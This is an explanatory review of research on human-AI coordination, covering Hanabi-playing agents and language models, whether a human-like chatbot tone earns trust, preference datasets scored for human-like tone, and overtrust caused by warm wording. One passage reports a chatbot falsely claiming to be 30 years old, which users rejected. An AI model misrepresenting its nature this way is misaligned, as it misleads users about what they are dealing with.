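A hint can carry a lot of unstated information that a newcomer could not work out just by assuming that their partner is cooperative. In a strategy for five players by Cox and colleagues, each possible instruction to a player, such as "play your leftmost card", has a number from 0 to 7. The player giving a hint adds up the numbers for all the hands they can see, divides by 8 and gives a hint that stands for the remainder. Each of the other players can see every hand in that sum except their own, so they can subtract the other hands' numbers to find their own instruction. Programs using this code average over 24 points out of 25.

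Agents can also develop private codes when they learn by playing with copies of themselves, a method called self-play. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) tried to prevent this with a training method designed for unfamiliar partners. People averaged 15.75 points with the resulting agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. Some Other-Play agents still use a colour hint to tell their partner to discard the fifth card, whichever cards the hint points to, so someone who expects a hint to be about those cards will misunderstand it.

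Siu and colleagues compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, which follows rules based on common human conventions. Twenty-nine people played three games with each agent without knowing which was which. The scores did not clearly differ (p = 0.71), although a study of this size could miss a moderate difference. Participants still preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and found it easier to understand. They also felt that it understood them better and was the better player. One person complained after Other-Play had failed to act on several hints, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

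The 19 players who rated themselves most experienced gave Other-Play lower ratings than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner prevents. They also point out that experience was significantly correlated with score only in games with SmartBot. However, the two correlations were close, at 0.25 for SmartBot and 0.19 for Other-Play.

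The experiment shows that people can do about as well with a partner they find hard to understand and still not want to play with it, but it doesn't establish that unfamiliar conventions were the reason. Other-Play may also have made more moves that looked foolish, and a player whose hint has just been ignored can't easily tell whether the partner was following a private convention or made a mistake.

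Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, tested such explanations with 241 people and eight agents. Each person played with two of the agents and rated their teamwork. Participants earned a dollar for each point of their average score, which gave them a reason to care about scoring well. Even so, the correlation between score and teamwork rating was only 0.35, and it fell to 0.20 when the analysis left out an agent that moved at random. At 0.20, differences in score account for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

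Participants could press a button whenever they found their partner's last move questionable. In 43% of the presses after the agent played a card, the agent should have known that the card wouldn't fit. After a discard, 13% of the presses were for throwing away a card that the agent should have known was playable. Blunders explain part of people's dissatisfaction, but more than half of the presses in each case were about something else. Some of the other moves may have followed a convention that the person didn't know.

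By the paper's estimate, teamwork ratings fall by 9 points, on a scale that runs to 35, for each percentage point increase in how often an agent discards a card it should know is playable. Apart from the random agent, none of the seven did this more than 0.5% of the time, so the estimate extends well beyond the data. With only seven agents, the correlation could also come from some other quality that the popular ones happened to share.

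The new results make the contrast between rule-based and learned agents look less important. SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings this time, possibly because fewer of the participants were experts; novices had also rated the two similarly in the first study. Some of the highest ratings went to learned agents trained with *Off-Belief Learning*. At the first level of this method, an agent interprets its partner's past moves as if they were random, so it learns little from a hint beyond the literal content. At each later level, it assumes that its partner plays like an agent at the level below.

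Implied meanings in Off-Belief Learning therefore develop from literal ones, much as they do in the rational speech act model. This may make them easier for a person to guess than an arbitrary code. Fukushima and colleagues analysed games between copies of these agents. Based on the literal information alone, they would have expected 15% to 24% of plays to fail from the second level up, but only 2% to 3% did. A learned agent can evidently rely heavily on implied meaning and still be a popular partner. But these agents also played very well and seldom blundered, so their popularity isn't clear evidence that people liked their conventions.

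### Language models as partners

Language models might have an advantage with people because they learn from human writing. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues tested a language model with simulated human partners in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025). They trained the simulated players on more than 100,000 two-player games from hanab.live, then improved them through self-play while keeping them close to human style. The simulated players' most likely move matched the real person's 63% of the time.

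An Off-Belief Learning agent averaged 21.0 points with them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, averaged 5.4, or 9.9 when its prompt described the website's conventions. Its median score was 0 either way, because a third mistake lost it all its points. In three-player games it scored much higher, 14.4 points without the description and 14.6 with it. The researchers ran only 100 games for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 1,000 for the other agents.

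A model may score low on this test for reasons other than failing to work out what a partner intends. The simulated players follow one community's conventions, which a sensible newcomer wouldn't know either, and models may also lose track of the cards. *Are LLMs Generalist Hanabi Agents?* (2025) tested 17 language models. The best averaged more than 15 points when the prompt included strategic advice and explicit deductions about the cards, but they still trailed experienced people. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), further training on Hanabi data raised a small model's scores to match those of strong commercial reasoning models. Current models would probably do better than those of 2025, but these scores can't show what people would think of them as partners.

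### From card games to conversation

Hanabi players benefit from implying things because the rules limit what they can say, but chatbots have no such limit. If a chatbot reports that some files are damaged, it can also say that it checked the rest and found them sound. The strongest result from the game is that people do better with an agent that implies things well, but this is a poor reason to make chatbots hint.

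Understanding what a partner implies should matter more in conversation, since users leave things unsaid however explicit the chatbot is. But the Hanabi evidence is weaker on this point, because Full did no better with people than Intentional. Unlike Full, a chatbot can ask what the user meant before acting, so a wrong guess need not count as a mistake.

Hanabi players also know exactly what they are trying to do and which cards their partner can see. In conversation, people have to build *common ground*, the knowledge that they share and know they share. After twenty messages about a report, a user may write "go back to the shorter one" and expect the chatbot to know which draft they mean. Hanabi does not test whether partners can develop such a reference together.

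Mistakes are also easier to notice in the game. When someone plays a card that doesn't fit, the players can see at once that somebody misunderstood, and they can adjust to their partner. A user who draws a wrong conclusion from a chatbot's reply may not find out until much later.

Siu and colleagues advise caution in applying their results to tasks with freer communication. In the later paper they argue that people will probably dislike obviously bad moves in other tasks as well, but that a preference for varied behaviour may not carry over. Someone working with a machine on an assembly line might want it to do the same thing every time.

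The danger of mismatched expectations probably does apply to chatbots. Full did worst with Outer because it read intentions into hints that Outer had not chosen for that purpose. A user has much the same problem when they look for hints in the wording of a chatbot that doesn't take into account what its words imply.

A closer test for chatbots would have people work with one repeatedly on a set of unfamiliar objects, such as machine parts. One version could learn the short names a user invents and use them in its replies, while another would need a full description each time. If both versions had the same tone, the experimenter could see whether shared names reduce errors and save time, and whether users also come to trust the chatbot on unrelated matters.

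## Whether sounding human earns trust and preference

British and American users seem to trust a chatbot slightly more when it sounds human, but this gain is much smaller than the trust it would lose by failing to understand a request. People who think their chat partner is a person also tend to trust it more, often because it has served them well. When people choose between two replies to the same message, they lean slightly towards the one that sounds less human. They want more warmth when they are upset than when they are writing code.

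### A bank chatbot that fails to understand

In *Effects of Humanlikeness and Conversational Breakdown on Trust in Chatbots*, Law, Følstad and van As (2022) asked 251 people, nearly all in Britain or the United States, to use a chatbot for an invented bank. Participants asked about loan interest rates, then asked how to apply for a loan, and finally requested an appointment with an adviser. One group of 121 used "Robin", a chatbot that had a human-looking picture, exchanged pleasantries and said "I". The other 130 used an "automated customer service agent" that gave the same information in impersonal phrases.

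The researchers also varied how the chatbot responded when participants asked how to apply for a loan. In some groups it understood at once. In others it failed to understand and asked for a rewording (a conversational breakdown). It then either understood the second attempt, which repaired the breakdown, or never understood.

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7, both in general and for each task. They also rated how human-like, natural and lifelike the chatbot seemed, and the last column of the table averages those three ratings.

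| Chatbot | General trust | Trust on the loan application | Perceived humanness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like, no breakdown | 5.32 | 5.64 | 4.35 |
| Human-like, repaired breakdown | 4.84 | 4.88 | 3.53 |
| Human-like, unrepaired breakdown | 3.46 | 1.40 | 2.92 |
| Impersonal, no breakdown | 4.72 | 4.77 | 3.18 |
| Impersonal, repaired breakdown | 4.59 | 4.55 | 3.09 |
| Impersonal, unrepaired breakdown | 3.29 | 1.33 | 2.57 |

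An unrepaired breakdown lowered general trust by about 1.65 points, while the human-like presentation raised it by about 0.35. A repaired breakdown lowered trust by only about 0.3 points, and that drop could be due to chance.

Law and colleagues conclude that making a chatbot more human-like to earn trust may be misguided. They write that the human-like version earned significantly more trust only on the first task. But their analysis also found a small effect on general trust (p = 0.033), with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.03 to 0.65 points. This effect is uncertain because it would not survive a correction for the five measures of trust they tested.

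The result for the first task is firmer. People trusted the human-like version, Robin, more than the impersonal one (5.73 against 5.24, p = 0.003). They had no good reason to, since both versions gave everyone the same correct interest rates. It is unclear which feature made the difference, because Robin had a name, a face and a friendlier style, and the impersonal version also introduced itself as automated.

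Law and colleagues found no sign that people forgive a human-like machine more readily when it fails, although some earlier experiments had suggested that they do. An unrepaired breakdown lowered general trust by 1.86 points for the human-like chatbot and 1.43 for the impersonal one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.65). *Humanizing Machines*, a 2025 review, cites studies in which human-like cues raised expectations, so that a single failure made users angrier. The bank experiment measured trust rather than anger, and people may get angrier with a friendly chatbot without trusting it any less.

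Trust on the third task was above 5 in every group, including the groups whose loan request had failed. Law and colleagues suggest that users can "forget" a breakdown once the chatbot works again. But participants filled in the questionnaire after using the chatbot, so they may have judged each task by whether it worked. General trust stayed low among people who had an unrepaired breakdown, which suggests they had not forgotten it.

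When participants explained in their own words what would make them trust a chatbot's advice, they mentioned qualities of the information, such as accuracy and clarity, 147 times. They mentioned being understood or misunderstood 67 times and conversational style 50 times.

The requests in this experiment were explicit, so the results show how much people mind when a chatbot misunderstands a plain request, not when it misses a hint. The chatbot that never understood users also gave them no help, so its low ratings may reflect the missing answer more than the feeling of being misunderstood. Current chatbots seldom fail on a question as simple as how to apply for a loan. If competing chatbots all understand such questions, tone may explain more of the difference in trust between them than it did in this experiment.

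### People who think their partner is human

In a small study by Elson, Derrick and Merino, *An Empirical Study Exploring Difference in Trust* (2021), 48 students imagined being stranded in a desert and then on a reef. They ranked items by how useful they would be for survival, discussed the ranking with an online partner, and could then revise it. The researchers told them the partner was a human survival expert, but it was a chatbot whose explanations came from an expert manual.

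At the end, 14 students thought their partner was human and 34 thought it was a chatbot. Those who thought it was human reported more trust after the second round (4.14 against about 3.6, p = 0.01). The gap after the first round was smaller and could have been due to chance (p = 0.08).

Lincoln Lu, Tom Kelleher and colleagues reported a similar link in *Measuring Consumer-Perceived Humanness of Online Organizational Agents* (2022). In their first study, 172 people chatted with human or automated agents from companies such as Amazon and Best Buy, and 63 could not tell which kind they had. When the University of Florida (2021) announced the research, it said that higher perceived humanness "led to" greater trust in the companies, and it mentioned only the 172 people in the first study.

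The evidence about trust came from a second study, according to *Perceived Humanness of Online Chat Agents*, from the UF College of Journalism and Communications. The Institute for Public Relations' *Consumer Perceived Humanness of Online Organizational Agents* reports that this study had 375 participants. People who found the agent more human-like also thought the company invested more in its relationship with customers, and they trusted the company more. Trust in the company may differ from trust in what the chatbot says. For example, a customer can be confident that Amazon will refund a broken kettle and still doubt its chatbot's advice on which kettle to buy.

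These correlations don't show that seeming human causes trust, because trusting the partner could also make it seem human. Elson and colleagues asked about the partner's identity only after both rounds, when the students had already received its advice. Students who found the advice good may have concluded that it came from the promised expert. Six students mentioned the partner's knowledge when asked why they thought it was human.

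Having to rephrase questions may also have made the partner seem both less human and less dependable. Among students who thought the partner was a chatbot, 11 complained that they had to phrase questions in a particular way. Elson and colleagues acknowledge that a third variable could explain their result and recommend experiments that vary humanness directly.

The bank experiment shows how strong such an effect can be. Unrepaired breakdowns lowered perceived humanness by about 1.0 point and general trust by about 1.65. Robin's name, face and style raised perceived humanness by about 0.65 points and trust by about 0.35. Trust therefore changed by about 1.6 points per point of perceived humanness when breakdowns caused the difference, but by only half a point when presentation did. A researcher who only correlated the two ratings would mix these effects and could greatly overestimate how much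 a friendlier style would raise trust.

The questionnaires may have strengthened the link. The trust scale in the survival study included items on deceptiveness and suspicion. Students who had worked out that their "human expert" was a chatbot had good reason to feel deceived, whatever they thought of its advice. Lu and colleagues' humanness scale included how natural and engaging the conversation was, so a satisfied customer might rate the agent as more human simply because it was pleasant to deal with. *The right kind of human-like* (Ischen, Wang and Smit, 2026) divides perceived human-likeness into three dimensions and recommends combining direct and indirect measures of each.

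Believing that a partner is human may still have some effect of its own. Telling customers that a sales agent is artificial can lower their trust in the company even when the service is flawless. But this effect comes from what people believe the agent is, and a friendly tone, such as Robin saying it is happy to help, need not change that belief.

### Experiments that vary how the chatbot talks

More recent experiments have varied how chatbots based on language models behave and measured the effect on trust. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, found that a more human-like chatbot increased anthropomorphism in every country they sampled, but that a design that increased trust or engagement in one country could reduce it in another.

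One reason may be that the same words make different impressions in different countries. *Humanizing Machines* gives the example of "maybe", which Americans tend to hear as polite and Koreans as evasive. An average across countries could hide such differences, and the bank experiment had too few participants from outside Britain and the United States to detect them.

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 115 people had more than 2,000 conversations with chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. The researchers distinguished *cognitive* empathy (understanding what someone thinks or feels) from *affective* empathy (sharing or responding to the feeling). Warmth and cognitive empathy predicted trust, usefulness, frustration and anthropomorphism. Competence predicted all of these except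 anthropomorphism.

Warmth therefore seems to matter for trust, even when researchers also vary the chatbot's capability. The effects were stronger when people discussed personal subjects, such as relationships, than objective ones. Someone who wants advice about a partner may reasonably count tact as part of a good answer, but it doesn't make a date or a dosage correct.

The result for competence looks inconsistent with the bank experiment, where breakdowns made the chatbot seem much less human. The kind of failure may explain the difference. Few people would twice fail to recognise an ordinary question, but a person can easily give a coherent answer that isn't very good. The measures may also have differed, since Law and colleagues asked how natural and lifelike the chatbot seemed, which differs slightly from asking whether it has a mind or feelings.

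Letting users choose the chatbot's personality might increase trust too, but the evidence is weak. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people sliders for eight personality traits. Trust averaged 3.57 out of 5 for AI in general before the study and 3.85 for this chatbot afterwards. The researchers suggest that using the system increased trust, but no comparison group used a chatbot with a fixed personality. People might also trust any competent chatbot they have just used more than they trust AI in general.

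### Scoring how human a reply sounds

Preference is easier to study at scale than trust because AI developers have collected hundreds of thousands of people's choices between two replies. In *HUMT DUMT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) devised HumT, a score for human-like tone, to check which kind of reply people had chosen.

The score uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to estimate how likely a text is to follow "He said" or "She said" and how likely it is to follow "It said". For a text *s*:

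HumT(s) = log { [P("He said" + s) + P("She said" + s)] / P("It said" + s) }

Suppose GPT-2 gives "He said Hello!" and "She said Hello!" a probability of 3 in a billion each, and "It said Hello!" a probability of 2 in a billion. The "He" and "She" versions total 6 in a billion, so the score is the natural logarithm of 6/2, or about 1.1. If the "It" version were more likely than the other two combined, as it might be for computer code, the score would be negative.

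GPT-2 may assign a higher probability to "he said" than to "it said" whatever comes next, because the phrase is more common. That makes a single score hard to interpret, but the bias should mostly cancel when researchers compare two replies to the same prompt.

The score rises with pronouns, especially "I", and with words associated with warmth, and falls with long words and analytical language. To check the score, Cheng and colleagues asked four students to judge whether texts seemed to come from a human-like source. The students agreed with one another fairly well, and the texts they called human-like had higher scores on average. But the students were familiar with the project, so their idea of a human-like text may have been closer to the researchers' than an ordinary user's would be.

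HumT also has limits. Its scores reflect what GPT-2 learned from mostly American English, not how readers react. It covers only the first 300 characters of a reply, so "I'd be happy to help!" affects the score at the start of a long answer but not at the end. It also measures only tone, so a reply that addresses what a user was hinting at could still score low if its advice is worded impersonally.

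Cheng and colleagues used the same method to score warmth, social closeness, status and femininity, for example by comparing "The friend said" with "The stranger said". Human-like replies tended to score high on social closeness (a correlation of 0.87) and low on status (−0.80). The correlation with warmth was only 0.45, so warmth accounts for about a fifth of the variation in HumT, and a finding about human-like tone isn't necessarily a finding about warmth. All these scores come from the same model, GPT-2, so some of the correlation may reflect patterns in that model rather than readers' impressions.

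### Which replies people chose

Preferred replies had lower average HumT scores in all five of the datasets that Cheng and colleagues examined. Two of the datasets, LMSys and PRISM, came from people comparing chatbots. LMSys has choices from about 14,000 internet addresses, and PRISM has choices from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The other three were collections that developers use to train models. In PRISM, the preference did not differ significantly by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models.

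Some of these choices don't show what chatbot users want. An AI model made the judgements in UltraFeedback, one of the training collections. Another, Stanford Human Preferences, consists of Reddit questions and people's replies.

Greetings were the exception. In PRISM, the preferred replies to greetings were about 3% more human-like than the others, although this difference was not statistically significant. People might prefer "Hi! How can I help you?" to "State your query" because someone who only says hello just needs a friendly answer.

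One sentence in Cheng and colleagues' paper contradicts its main conclusion. They give the mean score in PRISM as 0.08 for preferred replies and 0.04 for the rest, then say that preferred replies were 4% *less* human-like. They probably swapped the two numbers, because they report lower scores for preferred replies when presenting the figure that includes PRISM. It also fits that when they trained a model on preferred replies from PRISM and two other datasets, without selecting for tone, its replies became less human-like.

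The difference between the two scores is tiny, whichever way round they are. A score of 0.08 means that the "he said" and "she said" versions together are 1.08 times as likely as the "it said" version, which gives a human source a probability of 52.0%. A score of 0.04 gives 51.0%. PRISM had the largest difference of the five datasets. With so many replies, even a difference this small can be statistically significant, but that doesn't show that tone often decided which reply people chose.

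People may also have chosen better answers that happened to sound less human. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to make a piece of code run asynchronously. One model replies that it can help, while the other lists several methods. In another example, a user asks a chatbot's age and rejects the reply in which it claims to be 30 years old. The first user probably wanted an answer and the second an honest one, so their choices don't reveal much about tone. The replies came from more than 20 models of very different quality, so this problem could be widespread.

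PRISM includes many conversations about contested values, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that users especially dislike a human-like tone in these conversations because the model seems to be asserting an opinion. "I think pro-lifers are misguided" has a positive HumT score, but a reader who dislikes it may object to the opinion rather than the pronoun.

These results don't necessarily conflict with Kadambi and colleagues' finding that warmth increases trust, because people could enjoy a warm conversation and still choose the more direct of two replies when they see both. Participants in that study had whole conversations, whereas people comparing two replies can see that one opens with pleasantries and the other with the answer. The datasets also contain many practical questions, for which warmth is less useful.

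### A model trained to sound less human

Cheng and colleagues then trained a model, which they called DumT, to use a less human-like tone. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, and trained it on 500 pairs of replies in which people had preferred the less human-like one. They used *direct preference optimization*, which makes a model more likely to produce replies like the preferred one in each pair and less likely to produce replies like the other.

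They compared DumT with the original model on 500 prompts for which DumT's reply was noticeably less human-like. Three of the 492 participants, all in the United States, judged each pair of replies. DumT's reply won for 40% of the prompts and the original's for 36%. The difference is not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 points in the original's favour to 12 points in DumT's. DumT's lead was larger on prompts from PRISM (44% to 35%) than on those from UltraFeedback (38% to 37%).

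The result suggests that developers can remove a lot of human-like tone without making replies much less popular, though it doesn't show that people prefer the less human-like model. Removing that tone is useful if it carries risks, such as misleading users about what the system is.

People who preferred the original model called its replies friendly, personable and engaging. Others liked DumT for being less wordy and more to the point, or for giving more detail. DumT left out compliments on the question, pleasantries and follow-up questions, so people may have been responding to the extra information rather than the tone.

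A third reason was honesty. One prompt asked how to tell a five-year-old about a death in the family. The original model's reply began with condolences, and one judge objected, "I really don't like the AI implying that it's sorry". Another judge said AI models were patronising when they pretended to care. Someone who had just lost a relative might have reacted differently from a paid judge.

How people respond to a less human-like chatbot depends on how the human-like tone is removed. When Cheng and colleagues simply instructed a model to sound less human, people disliked the awkward, "robotic" replies. Writing can be impersonal and still be plain and fluent.

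Cheng and colleagues report that DumT performed as well as the original or better on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can tell the better of two replies. DumT's overall score was 70%, compared with 65% for the original, but on one set of easy chat comparisons the score fell from 91% to 12%. Most of this loss probably came from the training data or method rather than the selection for tone, since the model trained without regard to HumT fell to 22%. RewardBench scores also depend partly on style. In one set of mathematics problems, 94% of the wrong answers contained "I" and almost none of the right ones did.

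### Where people want warmth

Preferences become clearer when researchers ask about particular uses. In *Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2024), 327 office and other information workers adjusted a chatbot's tone for seven uses. They set five traits from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) and could see how the replies changed.

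Participants wanted the most empathy from a chatbot that supports wellbeing at work (an average setting of 3.41), less from one that handles customer service (2.96), and the least from one that helps with coding (2.14). They also wanted a chatbot to seem more like a person when it discussed their wellbeing (2.91) than when it helped with code (2.14). Humour was least welcome in customer service (1.77), where a joke could suggest that the company wasn't taking a complaint seriously.

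Even for wellbeing, the average setting was only a little above the middle of the scale. One participant said a highly empathetic chatbot felt like a trusted friend. Another said too much empathy in practical tasks produced "obnoxiously long-winded and low-value answers". Twelve people disliked any display of empathy from a chatbot, mostly because they found it insincere.

The settings show what people want in principle. The chatbots could not solve real problems, and probably few participants were in distress when they tried the wellbeing version. People choosing a tone for an imagined bad day may ask for more sympathy, or less, than they would want on a real one.

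People also disagree about the right tone for the same task. In one of Jayasiriwardene and colleagues' tasks, participants talked to a chatbot about the stress of an approaching deadline. 47% chose a lively, engaged and helpful chatbot, while 38% chose a calm one that scored low on most traits apart from *serviceability*, roughly its willingness and ability to help. In another task, about a nightmare of being chased by a giant talking sandwich, most chose a thoughtful and engaged chatbot.

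Jayasiriwardene and colleagues' participants emphasised serviceability more than any other trait in all three tasks, including the one about the nightmare. But a quarter of them said that moving the sliders made little difference to the replies, so some of the settings may have been guesses.

A single default tone will therefore suit some users better than others. A chatbot could let users choose its tone, or it could adapt to what they ask for. To adapt, it has to infer whether they want comfort or a solution, which they seldom state. For example, "I've got three deadlines tomorrow" could be a request for either.

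### Being understood and sounding human

Most of this evidence suggests that being understood matters more than a human-like tone when people want something done. In the bank experiment, the unrepaired breakdown had by far the largest effect on trust. Hota and Jokinen's participants preferred replies written with the user's intent in mind, although those replies also differed in tone and quality. Neither study makes clear how much people value being understood apart from the better answer that usually comes with it.

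In an older experiment, *Humanizing chatbots* (2019), Eun Go and S. Shyam Sundar had 141 people discuss digital cameras with an online shopping agent. They varied how human the agent looked, whether they called it a chatbot or a person, and how far its messages built on what the customer had said. Building on the customer's messages, which is something close to understanding, made up for an impersonal appearance. Calling the agent human also raised people's expectations of how responsive it would be. But a reply can build on earlier messages without showing any grasp of what they implied, and appearance is different from tone.

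Kadambi and colleagues came closer to testing understanding and tone together, because they varied both cognitive empathy and warmth. Both were associated with greater trust, so users seem to care about both. But cognitive empathy means recognising what a person thinks or feels. A chatbot may show it by saying "You seem worried about disappointing your manager" and still miss that the user is also asking for help with an email to the manager.

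Another study, which *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) lists as "Am I understood?", examines how embodiment and theory-of-mind behaviour together affect trust in chatbots. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. Embodiment means having some kind of body, so this study also does not compare understanding with tone.

A direct comparison would need four kinds of reply to a message such as "I don't know how to start this assignment." The chatbot could suggest a first step or miss the request and explain what an assignment is, either with or without sympathy. If the replies were equally long, an experimenter could measure how much understanding the request and showing sympathy each add. The sympathetic reply that misses the request would be especially informative, because users might forgive it for sounding kind or find it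 more annoying than the same mistake without sympathy.

Ratings alone might not separate warmth from clarity, because people tend to judge a reply as a whole. Mariacher, Schlögl and Monz (2021), in *Investigating Perceptions of Social Intelligence in Simulated Human-Chatbot Interactions*, wrote 89 chatbot messages designed to be authentic, clear or empathic, and asked 55 students to rate them on all three qualities. The ratings were strongly correlated, at 0.63 for clarity and empathy and 0.72 for clarity and authenticity. A reply's warmth may therefore raise its rating for clarity, and vice versa. Counting how often users have to rephrase a request would better measure whether the chatbot understood them, and planting some wrong answers would show whether a sympathetic tone makes people more likely to act on them.

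## Overtrust and other risks of treating a chatbot as a human speaker

Researchers often warn that if a chatbot converses like a person, users will think it has understanding or knowledge and then rely on it more than they should. Experiments confirm that human-like wording makes a chatbot seem more human, but they give little sign that it makes the chatbot seem more capable, and only weak evidence that it leads people to accept more wrong answers. Another danger is that users will interpret an answer's omissions, length and confidence as they would if a person had written it. This can happen even when the chatbot shows no warmth, and even to users who know it is a machine.

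### From human-like replies to beliefs about the chatbot

Gulati and Oliver propose that fluency, apparent empathy and quick, consistent replies build trust that is not based on the chatbot's reliability. They report no experiment, so the evidence for each of these effects has to come from other research.

Chatbots do write in human-like ways. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, identified 17 kinds of human-like behaviour in ChatGPT's replies, with examples such as "I completely understand" and "Glad you enjoyed it!" They read 2,000 replies from a public collection of conversations, along with replies to 100 prompts they designed to provoke such behaviour. Their results don't show how common the behaviour is, partly because they picked half of the 2,000 replies for containing words such as "I" and "you". They also defined the behaviour so broadly that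 a chatbot could hardly give a sensible answer without seeming human. For example, they counted "I see" as a reference to having a body, and the beginning of an answer about which language to learn as reasoning.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, propose the term *linguistic pareidolia* for the impression that fluent text comes from a thinking mind, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Until recently, only people could keep up a varied and relevant conversation, so listeners had good reason to treat one as a sign of thought. Freire and colleagues argue that fluent text now gives the same impression even to users who know that a program produced it. They have not tested this explanation. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review which found that people consistently attribute beliefs and intentions to systems that they acknowledge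 have none. People may often talk this way only for convenience, without believing that the system has a mind.

When researchers ask directly, many people say that chatbots have minds. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 90% rated it as intelligent and 75% as conscious. But when participants explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Many more mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%) or how well the chatbot understood their perspective (24%). The researchers suggest that asking about consciousness may prompt people to say they see it.

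In a second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested whether human-like design causes these beliefs. The most human-like version had a human name, a warm, informal and empathetic tone, and varying response times. People rated it about 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale than the plainest version, but not significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious. They also chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot in a game, and the amounts were practically the same for both versions. With a sample this large, anything beyond a small average effect is unlikely. But the game didn't test whether people believe the chatbot's facts, and nobody in the experiment asked for medical or financial advice.

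Kadambi and colleagues also found that seeming human and seeming trustworthy depend on different traits. Raising the chatbot's warmth from the lowest level to the highest increased perceived human-likeness by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale and trust by 0.6. Raising its competence increased trust by 2.3 points and had no clear effect on human-likeness. Users therefore seem fairly good at telling a friendly chatbot from a capable one, at least when the difference in capability is noticeable. A subtle factual error might not lower perceived competence.

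These experiments mostly varied tone, so they don't show what happens when a chatbot grasps implied meaning as a person would. The closest test is Kadambi and colleagues' comparison of two kinds of empathy. Users trusted a chatbot about half a point more when it inferred their state of mind than when it made little attempt to, but sharing their feelings earned it no extra trust. Being understood may be a better reason to trust a chatbot than being treated nicely. But the experiment didn't include deliberately wrong answers, so it can't show whether users also trusted the chatbot when it was wrong.

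### Which beliefs lead people to take advice

Believing that a chatbot has feelings appears to have different consequences from believing that it knows things. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 people in the United States which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. Participants then saw a choice labelled as ChatGPT's and could change their answer. These choices came from earlier participants, which let the researchers control the advice. Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness and for 20 other mental states.

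Participants gave ChatGPT an average rating of 59 on a scale from 1 to 100 for intelligence (abilities such as reasoning, memory and knowing), but only 12 for experience (such as happiness and fear). People who rated its intelligence higher were much more likely to take its advice, while those who rated its experience higher were slightly less likely to. Consciousness ratings had a weak negative correlation with taking advice (−0.10) but a positive one with how much people said they trusted ChatGPT in general (0.25). A study that used only the trust questionnaire would have suggested that believing a chatbot is conscious makes people follow its advice.

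This evidence is correlational. People may consider ChatGPT intelligent because it has given them good answers before, which would also be a sound reason to take its advice. The study doesn't measure overtrust well either. Participants switched answers in 58% of the cases where the advice contradicted them, but the advice was right 62.5% of the time and their own first answers were right 62.7% of the time. When there are only two choices and the adviser is about as accurate as the participant, switching neither helps nor hurts on average. Participants' final accuracy was 63.1%, almost the same as before the advice.

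*Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) compared language models that used standard American English with ones that used African American English or queer slang. It also found almost no correlation between people's general tendency to attribute human qualities to non-human things and how much they relied on the models (0.01 in one group and −0.02 in the other). This doesn't rule out an effect of the chatbot's wording, which researchers have to test by changing the wording and planting errors.

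### Human-like wording and wrong answers

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six difficult factual questions each, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was wrong half the time. For one group, the same answers began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the subject further. Participants could search the web or ask another chatbot before choosing one of four options.

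The table converts the researchers' estimates into changes in odds. A figure of 2 means that the warm version doubled the odds.

| Outcome | Odds with warm wording, relative to neutral | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was wrong | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.9 | 0.030 |
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was right | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.8 | 0.057 |
| Choosing the right answer when the chatbot was wrong | 0.7 | 0.4 to 1.3 | 0.347 |

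Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth contributes to over-reliance by increasing agreement with wrong answers. But their estimate of this increase is imprecise and would not be statistically significant after correcting for the several outcomes they tested. Warmth also seems to have raised agreement with right answers by about as much, so it may have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether or not it was right. Accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong did not clearly fall, possibly because some people who rejected its wrong answer picked one of the other two wrong options instead.

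The analysis also adjusted for trust, confidence and how hard people thought each question was for the chatbot, all of which participants reported after seeing the warm or neutral answers. If warmth affects reliance by changing these impressions, adjusting for them could hide part of its effect or distort it. An unadjusted comparison of how often each group accepted wrong answers would be easier to interpret.

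Even if the estimates are right, warmth does not necessarily do more harm than good. Suppose a neutral chatbot is right 90% of the time, and a user accepts 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. By a rough calculation from the table, for every 100 answers, warm wording would lead this user to accept about 11 more right ones and 2 more wrong ones. Rejecting good advice is also a problem. In the experiment, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much less likely to accept its right answers.

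Being able to check answers did not remove the problem, because checking was mostly habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited a website that wasn't an AI tool for all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more visited such sites less often, but warmth had no clear effect on these visits.

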